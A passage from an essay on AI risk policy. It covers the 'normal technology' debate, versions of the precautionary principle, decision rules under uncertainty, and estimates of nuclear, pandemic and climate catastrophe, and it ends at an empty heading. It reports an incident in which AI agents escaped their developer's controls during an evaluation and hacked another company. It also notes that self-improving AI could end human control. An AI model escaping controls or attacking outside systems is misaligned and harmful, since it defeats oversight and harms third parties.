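However, the strategy would work better in some futures than in others. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also favour open models and more competition, but acknowledge that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. They also concede that the US government has invested too little in resilience, because this takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. If hospitals have not fixed their systems by the time a dangerous model is ready, a short delay in its release may be the only protection.

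### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide whether to allow the next model. If it changes nothing, it accepts whatever risk there is. Narayanan and Kapoor also went further than their argument allowed when they wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader objected, that claim is as uncertain as any other on the subject. They have since given reasons for it, such as the dangers of depending on a few companies, but those reasons aren't based on a reference class or a tested theory either.

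Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on such events is useful and can inform policy. An explicit number lets others see how far two people disagree and whether someone's policies fit their stated beliefs, which words can hide. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent.

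Wide uncertainty can also be a reason for more caution. Suppose an official thinks there are nine chances in ten that the risk is one in a million, and one chance in ten that it is 10 percent. The average is about 1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the official made up those weights too. They also compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. With billions of lives at stake, an invented 1 percent could justify almost anything. But the comparison is weaker for someone who can't rule out a risk of several percent. That person doesn't need infinite stakes to want protection, and could use decision rules that don't require probabilities, including some versions of the precautionary principle.

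The argument about legitimacy also applies to developers. If a state may not restrict a company over a disputed belief that its system is dangerous, the people exposed to that system can ask why the company may act on a disputed belief that it is safe.

### Harm that does not wait for adoption

The sharpest disagreement is about what can happen before firms adopt AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks come mainly from deployment, not development. They expected companies to discover that a system was unreliable in low-stakes settings, long before trusting it with important decisions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and objects to giving "speculative" risks a low priority. Even if AI does spread slowly, a system could do harm from inside a laboratory, and so could a few people with access to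 it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's controls during an evaluation and hacked into another company, Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be*). The incident is strong evidence against relying on slow adoption for safety, because the damage happened during the testing that was meant to reveal dangerous behaviour. It does little to establish the probability of extinction, since a break-in falls far short of a takeover. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames poor governance, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary security and oversight matter a great deal. But the failure was in how a laboratory managed its own experiments, and rules for hospitals or car makers would not have covered that.

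Two months before the incident, Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They wrote that their case on misuse rests on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on how much societies invest in resilience. That answers the point about criminals better than the point about a system that escapes its developer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI that improves itself has also shifted. In September 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people need not worry so much about the speed of AI development, even if systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, perhaps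 through self-improvement.

In September 2026 Narayanan responded to a chart of how much of Anthropic's AI research its model Claude carries out. He didn't think it showed that an explosion in capabilities was near. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, he argued, yet they still need people, and the benefits to users remain unclear. The chart also showed no research at the highest level of automation. But he accepted that a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could end human control, and suggested that it might be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. A rule against that loop would restrict development itself, and he didn't use a probability of catastrophe to justify it.

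## What the precautionary principle says and how it is disputed

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require governments to act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. West Germany built its environmental policy on an early form of the idea in the mid-1970s, and the United Nations endorsed it in the World Charter for Nature in 1982. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a count of at least fourteen international documents that contain some version of it. He thinks the weak versions are plainly right but the strong ones give no guidance.

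Much of the principle's appeal comes from dangers that governments acted on too late. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, yet Britain did not ban every form of asbestos until 1999. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (Harremoës and colleagues, 2001), a collection of such cases from the European Environment Agency, reports a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have led to about 34,000 fewer victims in the Netherlands and saved the country 19 billion euros in building and compensation costs. In 1965, the link between asbestos and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) was plausible but unproven.

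The estimate is good evidence that waiting for proof can be deadly. But a book of missed warnings can't show how often early warnings are false. For the second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and judged that only four really were. This suggests that overreaction is rarer than critics claim, but it doesn't establish the overall rate of false alarms.

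### Three official versions

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They may still do nothing for other reasons, for example because every available measure costs too much.

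In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It says the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public, and that decision-makers must work openly and democratically and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

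Some critics take the burden of proof to mean that the proponent must prove complete safety, which nobody could do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls this a misconception. The proponent has to show safety only to a set standard, instead of opponents having to show danger. Who bears the burden also affects how much is learned about the risks. A company that needs approval to sell a chemical has to test it, but has little reason to study it if sales are allowed until somebody proves harm.

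European law already requires producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives to show that their products are safe. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to show the danger of most other products, and authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer only case by case.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) deals mainly with how to choose a response. Officials may invoke the principle once they have identified a possible danger and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. How much risk is acceptable is then a political judgment. Measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with earlier measures, and officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The response can be anything from a research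 project to a law. A total ban can be excessive, though it is sometimes the only measure that would work.

Officials should review each measure as the science develops, but may keep it as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high. A provisional ban could therefore last indefinitely if nobody did the research. To prevent this, the Commission wants measures that can make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

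All three versions combine a harm condition, an evidence condition and a prescribed response:

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
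| European Commission, 2000 | Harm beyond the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern, but a risk too uncertain to determine | Take proportionate measures and review them |

The three parts can vary together. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify only more research, while somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to tell the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The economist Alan Randall would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. On his view, a monitored trial should require less evidence than a ban that produces none.

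### Maximin and its conditions

None of the official texts contains a rule for comparing a possible disaster with a likely benefit. Philosophers have often used maximin for this, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company deploy a new technology that might be dangerous. The values are invented:

| Option | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous | Worst outcome |
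|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, the expected values are

Deploy: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

Wait: 20(1 − p) + 0 = 20 − 20p

They are equal when 1,080p = 80, so p is about 7.4 percent. Deploying has the higher expected value if the risk is lower than that, and waiting does if it is higher.

Maximin favours waiting however small the risk, because it compares only the worst outcomes, 0 and −1,000, and does not use p. This helps when nobody knows p. But if p were known to be one in a billion, the government would be giving up a nearly certain 80 units to avoid an expected loss of about a millionth of a unit.

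The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under conditions that he adapted in 2006 from John Rawls's theory of justice. He calls the result the "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle". It applies when

1. nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
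3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes are realistic.

Whether the government in the example meets the second condition depends on what the 100 units are. It may not care much about extra profit for a rich country, but it should care a great deal about a cure for people who are dying. Bostrom's heart patient wouldn't meet the conditions, because waiting guarantees only death within months.

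Greg Bognar, another philosopher, thinks the conditions make maximin redundant. He would treat unknown possibilities as equally likely and maximise expected value. With p at 50 percent, deploying is worth −450 and waiting 10, so this method also favours waiting. Defenders of the principle reply that equal probabilities create only an illusion of control. The answer can also depend on how someone counts the possibilities. If they list twenty equally likely cases and the technology is dangerous in one, p is 5 percent and the same method favours deploying.

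*There is no core to precaution* raises a different objection, that no single decision rule captures what careful people do. The paper describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that together they fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. It also argues that these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Now suppose that waiting exposes the country to a possible pandemic that only the new technology could prevent, with a loss of 1,000 units as well. Both options have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin no longer ranks one above the other. If the loss from the pandemic were 1,001, deploying would be the maximin choice, however unlikely the pandemic was.

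People can still decide by expected value, but only if they supply the probabilities that the principle was meant to do without. If the chance of the pandemic is 2 percent, waiting is worth 0.98 × (20 − 20p) − 20, and the highest risk at which the government should deploy rises from 7.4 to about 9.3 percent.

Some writers prefer minimax regret, a rule that measures how far each outcome falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the original table, deploying could fall short by up to 1,000 and waiting by up to 80, so the rule favours waiting. Once the pandemic is possible, waiting could fall short by 1,100, the difference between 100 and −1,000, so the rule favours deploying. Chisholm and Clarke like minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that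 taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome, which is what maximin does. Neither rule takes into account how likely the pandemic is.

Sunstein's main objection generalises this difficulty. He takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever a possible risk to health, safety or the environment meets a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost of regulating is high. But regulation nearly always creates possible risks of its own, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

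Slow approval of medicines, for example, protects patients from badly tested drugs but also delays their access to useful ones. Without nuclear power, a country may burn more coal. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water was expected to save between 5 and 112 lives a year, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would close some water companies and lead their customers to dig private wells with even more arsenic in the water.

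Sunstein argues that people overlook such effects because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature too much and remember vivid disasters. In the table, they would notice the −1,000 for deploying and forget that waiting could end as badly.

Precaution may have caused deaths in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The country shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimate that the higher prices led people to use less energy in cold weather, causing at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. They contrast this with a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation. However, the shutdown could prevent only further accidents, so the relevant comparison is with the deaths those might have caused,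 which are much harder to estimate.

Sunstein has similar doubts about the Soviet decision to move 400,000 people away from Chernobyl's fallout. He quotes a radiation specialist who thought the authorities should have compared the harm they were preventing with the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation could cause.

### Replies to the paralysis objection

Randall answers that Sunstein criticises an unusual version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and cases such as asbestos suggest that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein can point to some real examples of the version he criticises, though. One European conference on the seas declared that even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is sufficiently serious.

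Others reply that governments have a stronger duty not to harm people than to benefit them, so approving something harmful is worse than losing a benefit through caution. This could be a reason to risk delaying a cure rather than risk approving a dangerous drug. The argument is weaker in a case like Japan's, where the precaution itself may have killed people.

Versions of the principle that are weak enough to avoid paralysis are criticised for requiring nothing. Sunstein considers it a truism that governments may act without conclusive proof, though he thinks it worth repeating because some people deny it. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that costly steps against global warming should wait until it was known to be a problem.

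The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that even a weak version of the principle limits how governments can make decisions. If uncertainty must never be a reason for inaction, they can't rely on a cost-benefit analysis that needs numerical probabilities when there aren't any. They have to use another method, though the principle doesn't specify which.

Precise versions of the principle can also rule out every option. Martin Peterson once proposed a rule that removes every option with any chance of an outcome below a set limit. In the original table, a limit of −500 removes deployment but leaves waiting. With the pandemic added, it removes both. Peterson later argued that sufficiently precise versions are incoherent. Stewart (2025) discusses this claim in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Peterson's proof assumes that people can list and rank every outcome and compare their likelihoods.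 Randall objects that ordinary risk analysis already works well in those conditions, and that the principle is for cases where they don't hold.

### Versions built for catastrophe

Many philosophers now doubt that a single precautionary principle covers everything. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe that writers increasingly advocate a version that applies only to possible catastrophes. Sunstein (2006) defended such a version in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, three years after attacking the strong principle. He argued that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case.

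He gave three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits only in the distant future. And a danger with unknown probabilities needs different treatment from one with known probabilities. The first reason appeals to expected value, so his version of the principle corrects the usual calculation as well as adding to it.

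In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues base their version of the principle on ruin, meaning harm so complete that nobody can recover from it. A small chance of ruin adds up if people take it repeatedly, just as a low yearly hazard rate does. Averages are misleading because later gains can't compensate someone who is already ruined. Taleb and colleagues would therefore forbid any action with a suspected risk of severe global harm unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe.

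"The Precautionary Principle", a paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, confines its rule to harms that can spread through a whole system. A nuclear power station can cause terrible damage, but they think the damage stays local enough for ordinary risk management. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and their effects may be impossible to reverse. Many biologists would dispute that judgment, and someone can reject it while accepting the paper's argument about ruin.

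Waiting can also carry a repeated risk, as it does in a world with nuclear arsenals, so the argument from ruin is strongest when waiting is safe.

Steel argues that a usable version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the least costly. To apply the principle, they decide what level of safety they want, then set the evidence requirement as low as they can without producing contradictory advice.

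Suppose experiments suggest that the technology in the worked example is dangerous, while the pandemic is only imagined. A rule that counted every imaginable catastrophe would prohibit both deploying and waiting, so it would fail the test. If the rule required some experimental support, it would prohibit only deploying, and the government could then look for the cheapest adequate precaution, perhaps a small trial. If the evidence for both dangers were equally good, no evidence requirement could separate them, and the government would need a third option, such as deploying the technology only where the pandemic threat was greatest.

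### Far-fetched harms

Precautionary rules for catastrophes give little weight to how unlikely the catastrophe is, so a far-fetched scenario could trigger them if its outcome were bad enough. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that such scenarios can also count against any precaution. If a pesticide should be banned because it could conceivably end civilisation, then the ban should be forbidden too, since it could conceivably start a world war.

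The usual answer is to require that a harm be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about precaution and climate change, says that scholars who dispute nearly everything else about the principle seem to agree on this. David Resnik says people can judge a threat without a probability by asking how simple the hypothesis is, whether it fits with other knowledge, whether it explains anything and whether something similar has happened before. A threat can be plausible in this sense and still be very unlikely. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was worth checking because it rested on a physical mechanism, and physicists then ruled it out. Nobody has proposed a comparable mechanism by which a pesticide ban would start a world war.

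The plausibility threshold excludes absurd cases, but nobody has found a principled way to decide exactly where to set it. Its position matters a great deal under maximin, because a catastrophe just above the threshold can determine the decision, while one just below it is ignored. Experts who could not agree on how probable a catastrophe is may also disagree on whether it is plausible.

Regulators often avoid this problem with a fixed safety margin. Toxicologists, for example, commonly take the dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. The margin protects people without anyone claiming to know the true risk. It works for doses, which officials can reduce gradually, but not for a decision people can make only once.

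### The proactionary principle and permissionless innovation

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It holds that people's freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity, and therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict an activity. More wants decisions to rest on science instead of popular fears, and to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. He would treat natural and technological risks alike and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.

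More also asks for proportionate restrictions and regular review, as the European Commission does. The two differ most when a harm would be terrible but its probability is low or unknown. More would consider a restriction only if the harm were severe and had a significant probability, so a small chance of extinction might not qualify. The Commission requires grounds for concern but sets no minimum probability.

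In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission. He thinks developers should be able to continue unless someone makes a compelling case that their invention will seriously harm society, and that people can deal with problems if they appear. He holds this view mainly because societies learn by trial and error. He also argues that policies based on worst-case scenarios prevent the most beneficial outcomes.

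Trial and error works only if people survive their mistakes, and Thierer allows prior restraint against the gravest harms, such as those that are immediate and catastrophic. Much of his disagreement with advocates of precaution is therefore about who must prove what. In 1965, the Wingspread rule would have required asbestos companies to show that their product was safe, whereas Thierer's rule would have required their opponents to make a compelling case against it while people went on using it. The opponents could probably have made that case even without the evidence on mesothelioma, because doctors had known for decades that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs.

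## How dangerous the century is apart from AI

The case for launching advanced AI early is stronger if other dangers are likely to end civilisation soon. Estimates of the risk from those dangers this century range from about 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

### Natural dangers

Natural hazards are the only ones with a long record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) to put an upper bound on the extinction risk from all natural hazards combined, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and hazards nobody has identified. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were a constant one in 87,000 a year, a species would have only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long. At one in 14,000, the chance would be about one in a million, so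 they regard any higher rate as practically ruled out.

The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. Applying the 10 percent standard to that record lowers the limit to one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 percent a century. This limit is less secure, because several species within the genus died out while the genus survived.

Another problem is that only survivors can look back. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, any species that studies its own fossils will find a long history, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters using four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its past.

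In the simplest model, the decisive step happens by chance, with the same probability each year. Correcting for survivorship then raises the limits by less than a factor of two, even if the step would normally take billions of years. This is because the few species that succeed in a very dangerous world succeed early. For example, if species typically lasted 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, most scientists who ever existed would find that their species was only about 1,000 years old.

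The correction fails if the step takes a fixed time that luck cannot shorten, because a long history is then no evidence about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible, since it means humanity could have been lucky enough to survive against odds of hundreds of millions to one but not to develop early. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, long before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

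The fossil record of other mammals, which doesn't depend on human survival, also fits the limits. But the limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Even so, modern conditions would have to have made natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous for it to carry a one in 1,000 yearly chance of human extinction. Natural dangers are therefore almost no reason to deploy AI faster.

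### Nuclear war

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war could come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, so harvests would fail far from the fighting. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues modelled the fires differently in 2019 and expected much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere.

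Extinction would take much more than that. Cold, famine and disorder would have to kill everyone in every region, or leave only groups too small and scattered to sustain themselves.

The best collection of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For more than four months, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts on various risks.

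According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median nuclear expert gave 8 percent, though only 13 experts answered. For extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 0.074 percent for superforecasters and 0.55 percent for experts. The medians imply, very roughly, that superforecasters expected one in fifty nuclear catastrophes that killed over a tenth of humanity to end in extinction, and experts expected one in fifteen.

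Estimates calculated from history are no more precise. Barrett and colleagues were 90 percent confident that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lay between 0.001 and 7 percent. If the yearly chance stayed constant for a century, the total would be 0.1 percent at the low end, and war would be almost certain at the high end. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, worry that officials will see such a wide range as a sign of ignorance and disregard it. They think the high upper end is a reason to pay attention.

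### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. By one estimate, epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed 90 percent of the Indigenous people of the Americas. An engineered pathogen could be worse than either. Gopal and colleagues (2023) describe a "wildfire" pandemic that brings down civilisation by disrupting food, water, power and policing, and a "stealth" pandemic that infects most people before symptoms appear.

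To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. An ordinary human disease would probably run out of people to infect first.

Mirror bacteria might not have that limit. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use the right-handed versions. Nobody has made one. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to eat it. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards creating such organisms. They warned that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. An island would then be no refuge, because its crops could die too. The biologists based their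 argument on biological mechanisms and didn't estimate a probability.

Estimates of the total existential risk from engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 30, according to the database of existential risk estimates in Aird (2020). His figure is a personal judgement made without a formula. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extrapolated from the death tolls of past biological attacks, assuming that larger attacks become rarer in a regular way. Their yearly figure comes to about 0.02 percent a century. The extrapolation can't allow for a weapon unlike any that people have used.

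In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01 percent, and the median expert put it at 1 percent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the best available source on biological catastrophe, but these forecasts received less scrutiny than the others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers asked about pathogens only in separate surveys because they feared spreading dangerous information.

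### Climate change

Climate change could cause a global catastrophe through failed harvests, lethal heat, disease and the resulting conflicts. It could cause extinction directly only if nearly the whole planet became too hot for people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rough 1 percent chance of 20 degrees of warming, but that guess dates from 2009. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 degrees.

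Worse outcomes are possible. In one model, low clouds that reflect sunlight break up when carbon dioxide reaches about three times today's level, and their loss adds another 8 degrees of warming.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000 over the century. After a long review of the evidence, the researcher John Halstead found it hard to put the direct risk of extinction above one in 100,000 over all time. Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst cases, including those in which climate change makes other disasters more likely. Halstead and Kemp's team could both be right, since heat alone may be very unlikely to kill everyone while the indirect effects remain poorly understood.

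### Comparing the totals

People still cite two older figures. In 2008, Oxford researchers surveyed participants in a conference on global catastrophic risks, and the median answer was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year. It used this figure to decide how much weight to give benefits to later generations, and Aird leaves the figure out of his database because nobody meant it as an estimate. Rowe and Beard warn that people easily misapply figures made for another purpose, such as setting a discount rate.

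The last column of the table combines the separate estimates for dangers other than AI as if they were independent.

| Estimate | What it counts | Method | All dangers | Apart from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review, 2006 | Extinction within a century | Assumption made to set a discount rate | 9.5% | Not separated |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | Median of conference participants | 19% | About 8% |
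| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | One scholar's judgement, danger by danger | About 17% | About 9% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median forecast | 1% | About 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median forecast | 6% | About 1.5% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median forecast | 9% | About 6% |
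| Tournament experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median forecast | 20% | At least 8%, from nuclear war alone |

The last column may be too low, because the medians for individual risks don't necessarily add up to the median for total risk. The superforecasters' separate answers on AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to less than half of their 1 percent total for extinction. In the Oxford survey, the named dangers, including AI, add up to about 13 percent, but the total is 19 percent.

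Almost all of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimate comes from engineered pandemics and other or unforeseen technologies. Nuclear war and climate change, the two dangers that already exist on a large scale, together contribute only about 0.2 percentage points.

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources for *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020) and found that 45 percent relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument. They rated individual judgements low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. Ordinary surveys did somewhat better on both. They also gave low marks to simple models built on historical data, although these look more objective. Two groups of researchers used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza,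 and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

They recommend structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The tournament came closer to this than the Oxford survey, so it deserves more weight. But its two groups still disagreed widely. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

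The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which existential risk is a leading concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to do so for the others. Some of the disagreement may therefore come more from people's general sense of how fragile the world is than from their views on specific dangers such as bombs or viruses.

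Results so far don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them, and accuracy had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change. That rule does well over most short periods, but it would have missed the start of the world war in 1914.

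The best time to launch a powerful AI system depends on which estimate of the dangers other than AI is used. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 10 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. The delay that gives humanity the best chance of surviving is then about 24 years using Ord's figure, about 39 using the experts' figure for extinction, and about 68 using the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

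### Whether the danger is growing

A longer list of dangers does not necessarily mean a higher total risk. Five independent risks of 2 percent each give a total of 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent, slightly less than a single risk of 10 percent.

The list of feared dangers has changed since 2008. The Oxford survey put the chance of extinction from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom) at 5 percent, more than twice its figure for engineered pandemics. Ord included nanotechnology in a group of miscellaneous technologies and gave the whole group 2 percent. Yet apart from AI, his total and the survey's are nearly the same. New dangers may happen to be almost exactly as large as the one they replaced, but it seems at least as likely that people have a fairly stable level of worry and distribute it among whatever dangers are prominent at the time.

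There is a strong case that risk has risen over a longer period. Before 1945 humanity faced mainly natural dangers, which probably carried an extinction risk of no more than 0.01 percent a century. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war alone is several times that. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, on his estimate, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their most conservative yearly limit for natural dangers, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction.

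Whether risk has risen since the Cold War is much less clear. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at its peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. But having fewer warheads doesn't reduce the danger proportionally. India and Pakistan together have only a few hundred, and Xia and colleagues still expect a nuclear war between the two countries to starve billions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Making a dangerous pathogen has also become cheaper and requires less skill than it once did.

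In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while some developments in biology had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He did not replace his one-in-six total.

An estimate of risk can also fall because people learn more. Astronomers have now tracked about 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and they put the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the next century at about one in 120,000. Tracking lowered the estimate without changing the asteroids' paths.

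The best-known indicator of rising danger is the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest since the clock began in 1947. A panel of experts chooses the time by judgement, and the minutes and seconds don't correspond to probabilities. The move from 89 seconds in 2025 therefore reflects the panel's greater worry but doesn't measure an increase in risk. Recent settings also aren't comparable with those of the 1950s, because the clock now covers climate change, biology and AI as well as nuclear weapons. Nor does it track short crises. It stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended before anyone could reset it. The panel's reasons for concern, such as the collapse of arms control, are still worth taking seriously.

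### When disasters combine

Most estimates cover one danger at a time, although real catastrophes seldom have one cause. Beard and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which an event starts the damage, connected systems spread it across the world and people fail to contain it. A country recovering from nuclear war might be unable to stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war and a severe pandemic each have a 4 percent chance of happening this century, and that humanity could survive either but perhaps not both. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.16 percent. If a war would raise the chance of a pandemic to 20 percent, still assuming 4 percent overall for each, the chance of both is 0.8 percent, five times as high. The chance of at least one disaster falls slightly, from 7.8 to 7.2 percent, because the two would more often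 occur together. The estimated chance of a catastrophe could therefore fall while the risk of extinction rose.

Climate change probably matters most because it makes other risks worse. Ord guessed that a century without it would have between 0.1 and 1 percentage point less existential risk, because countries would quarrel less and have more money and attention for other dangers. He put the risk of climate change directly causing an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent.

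### Recovery after a collapse

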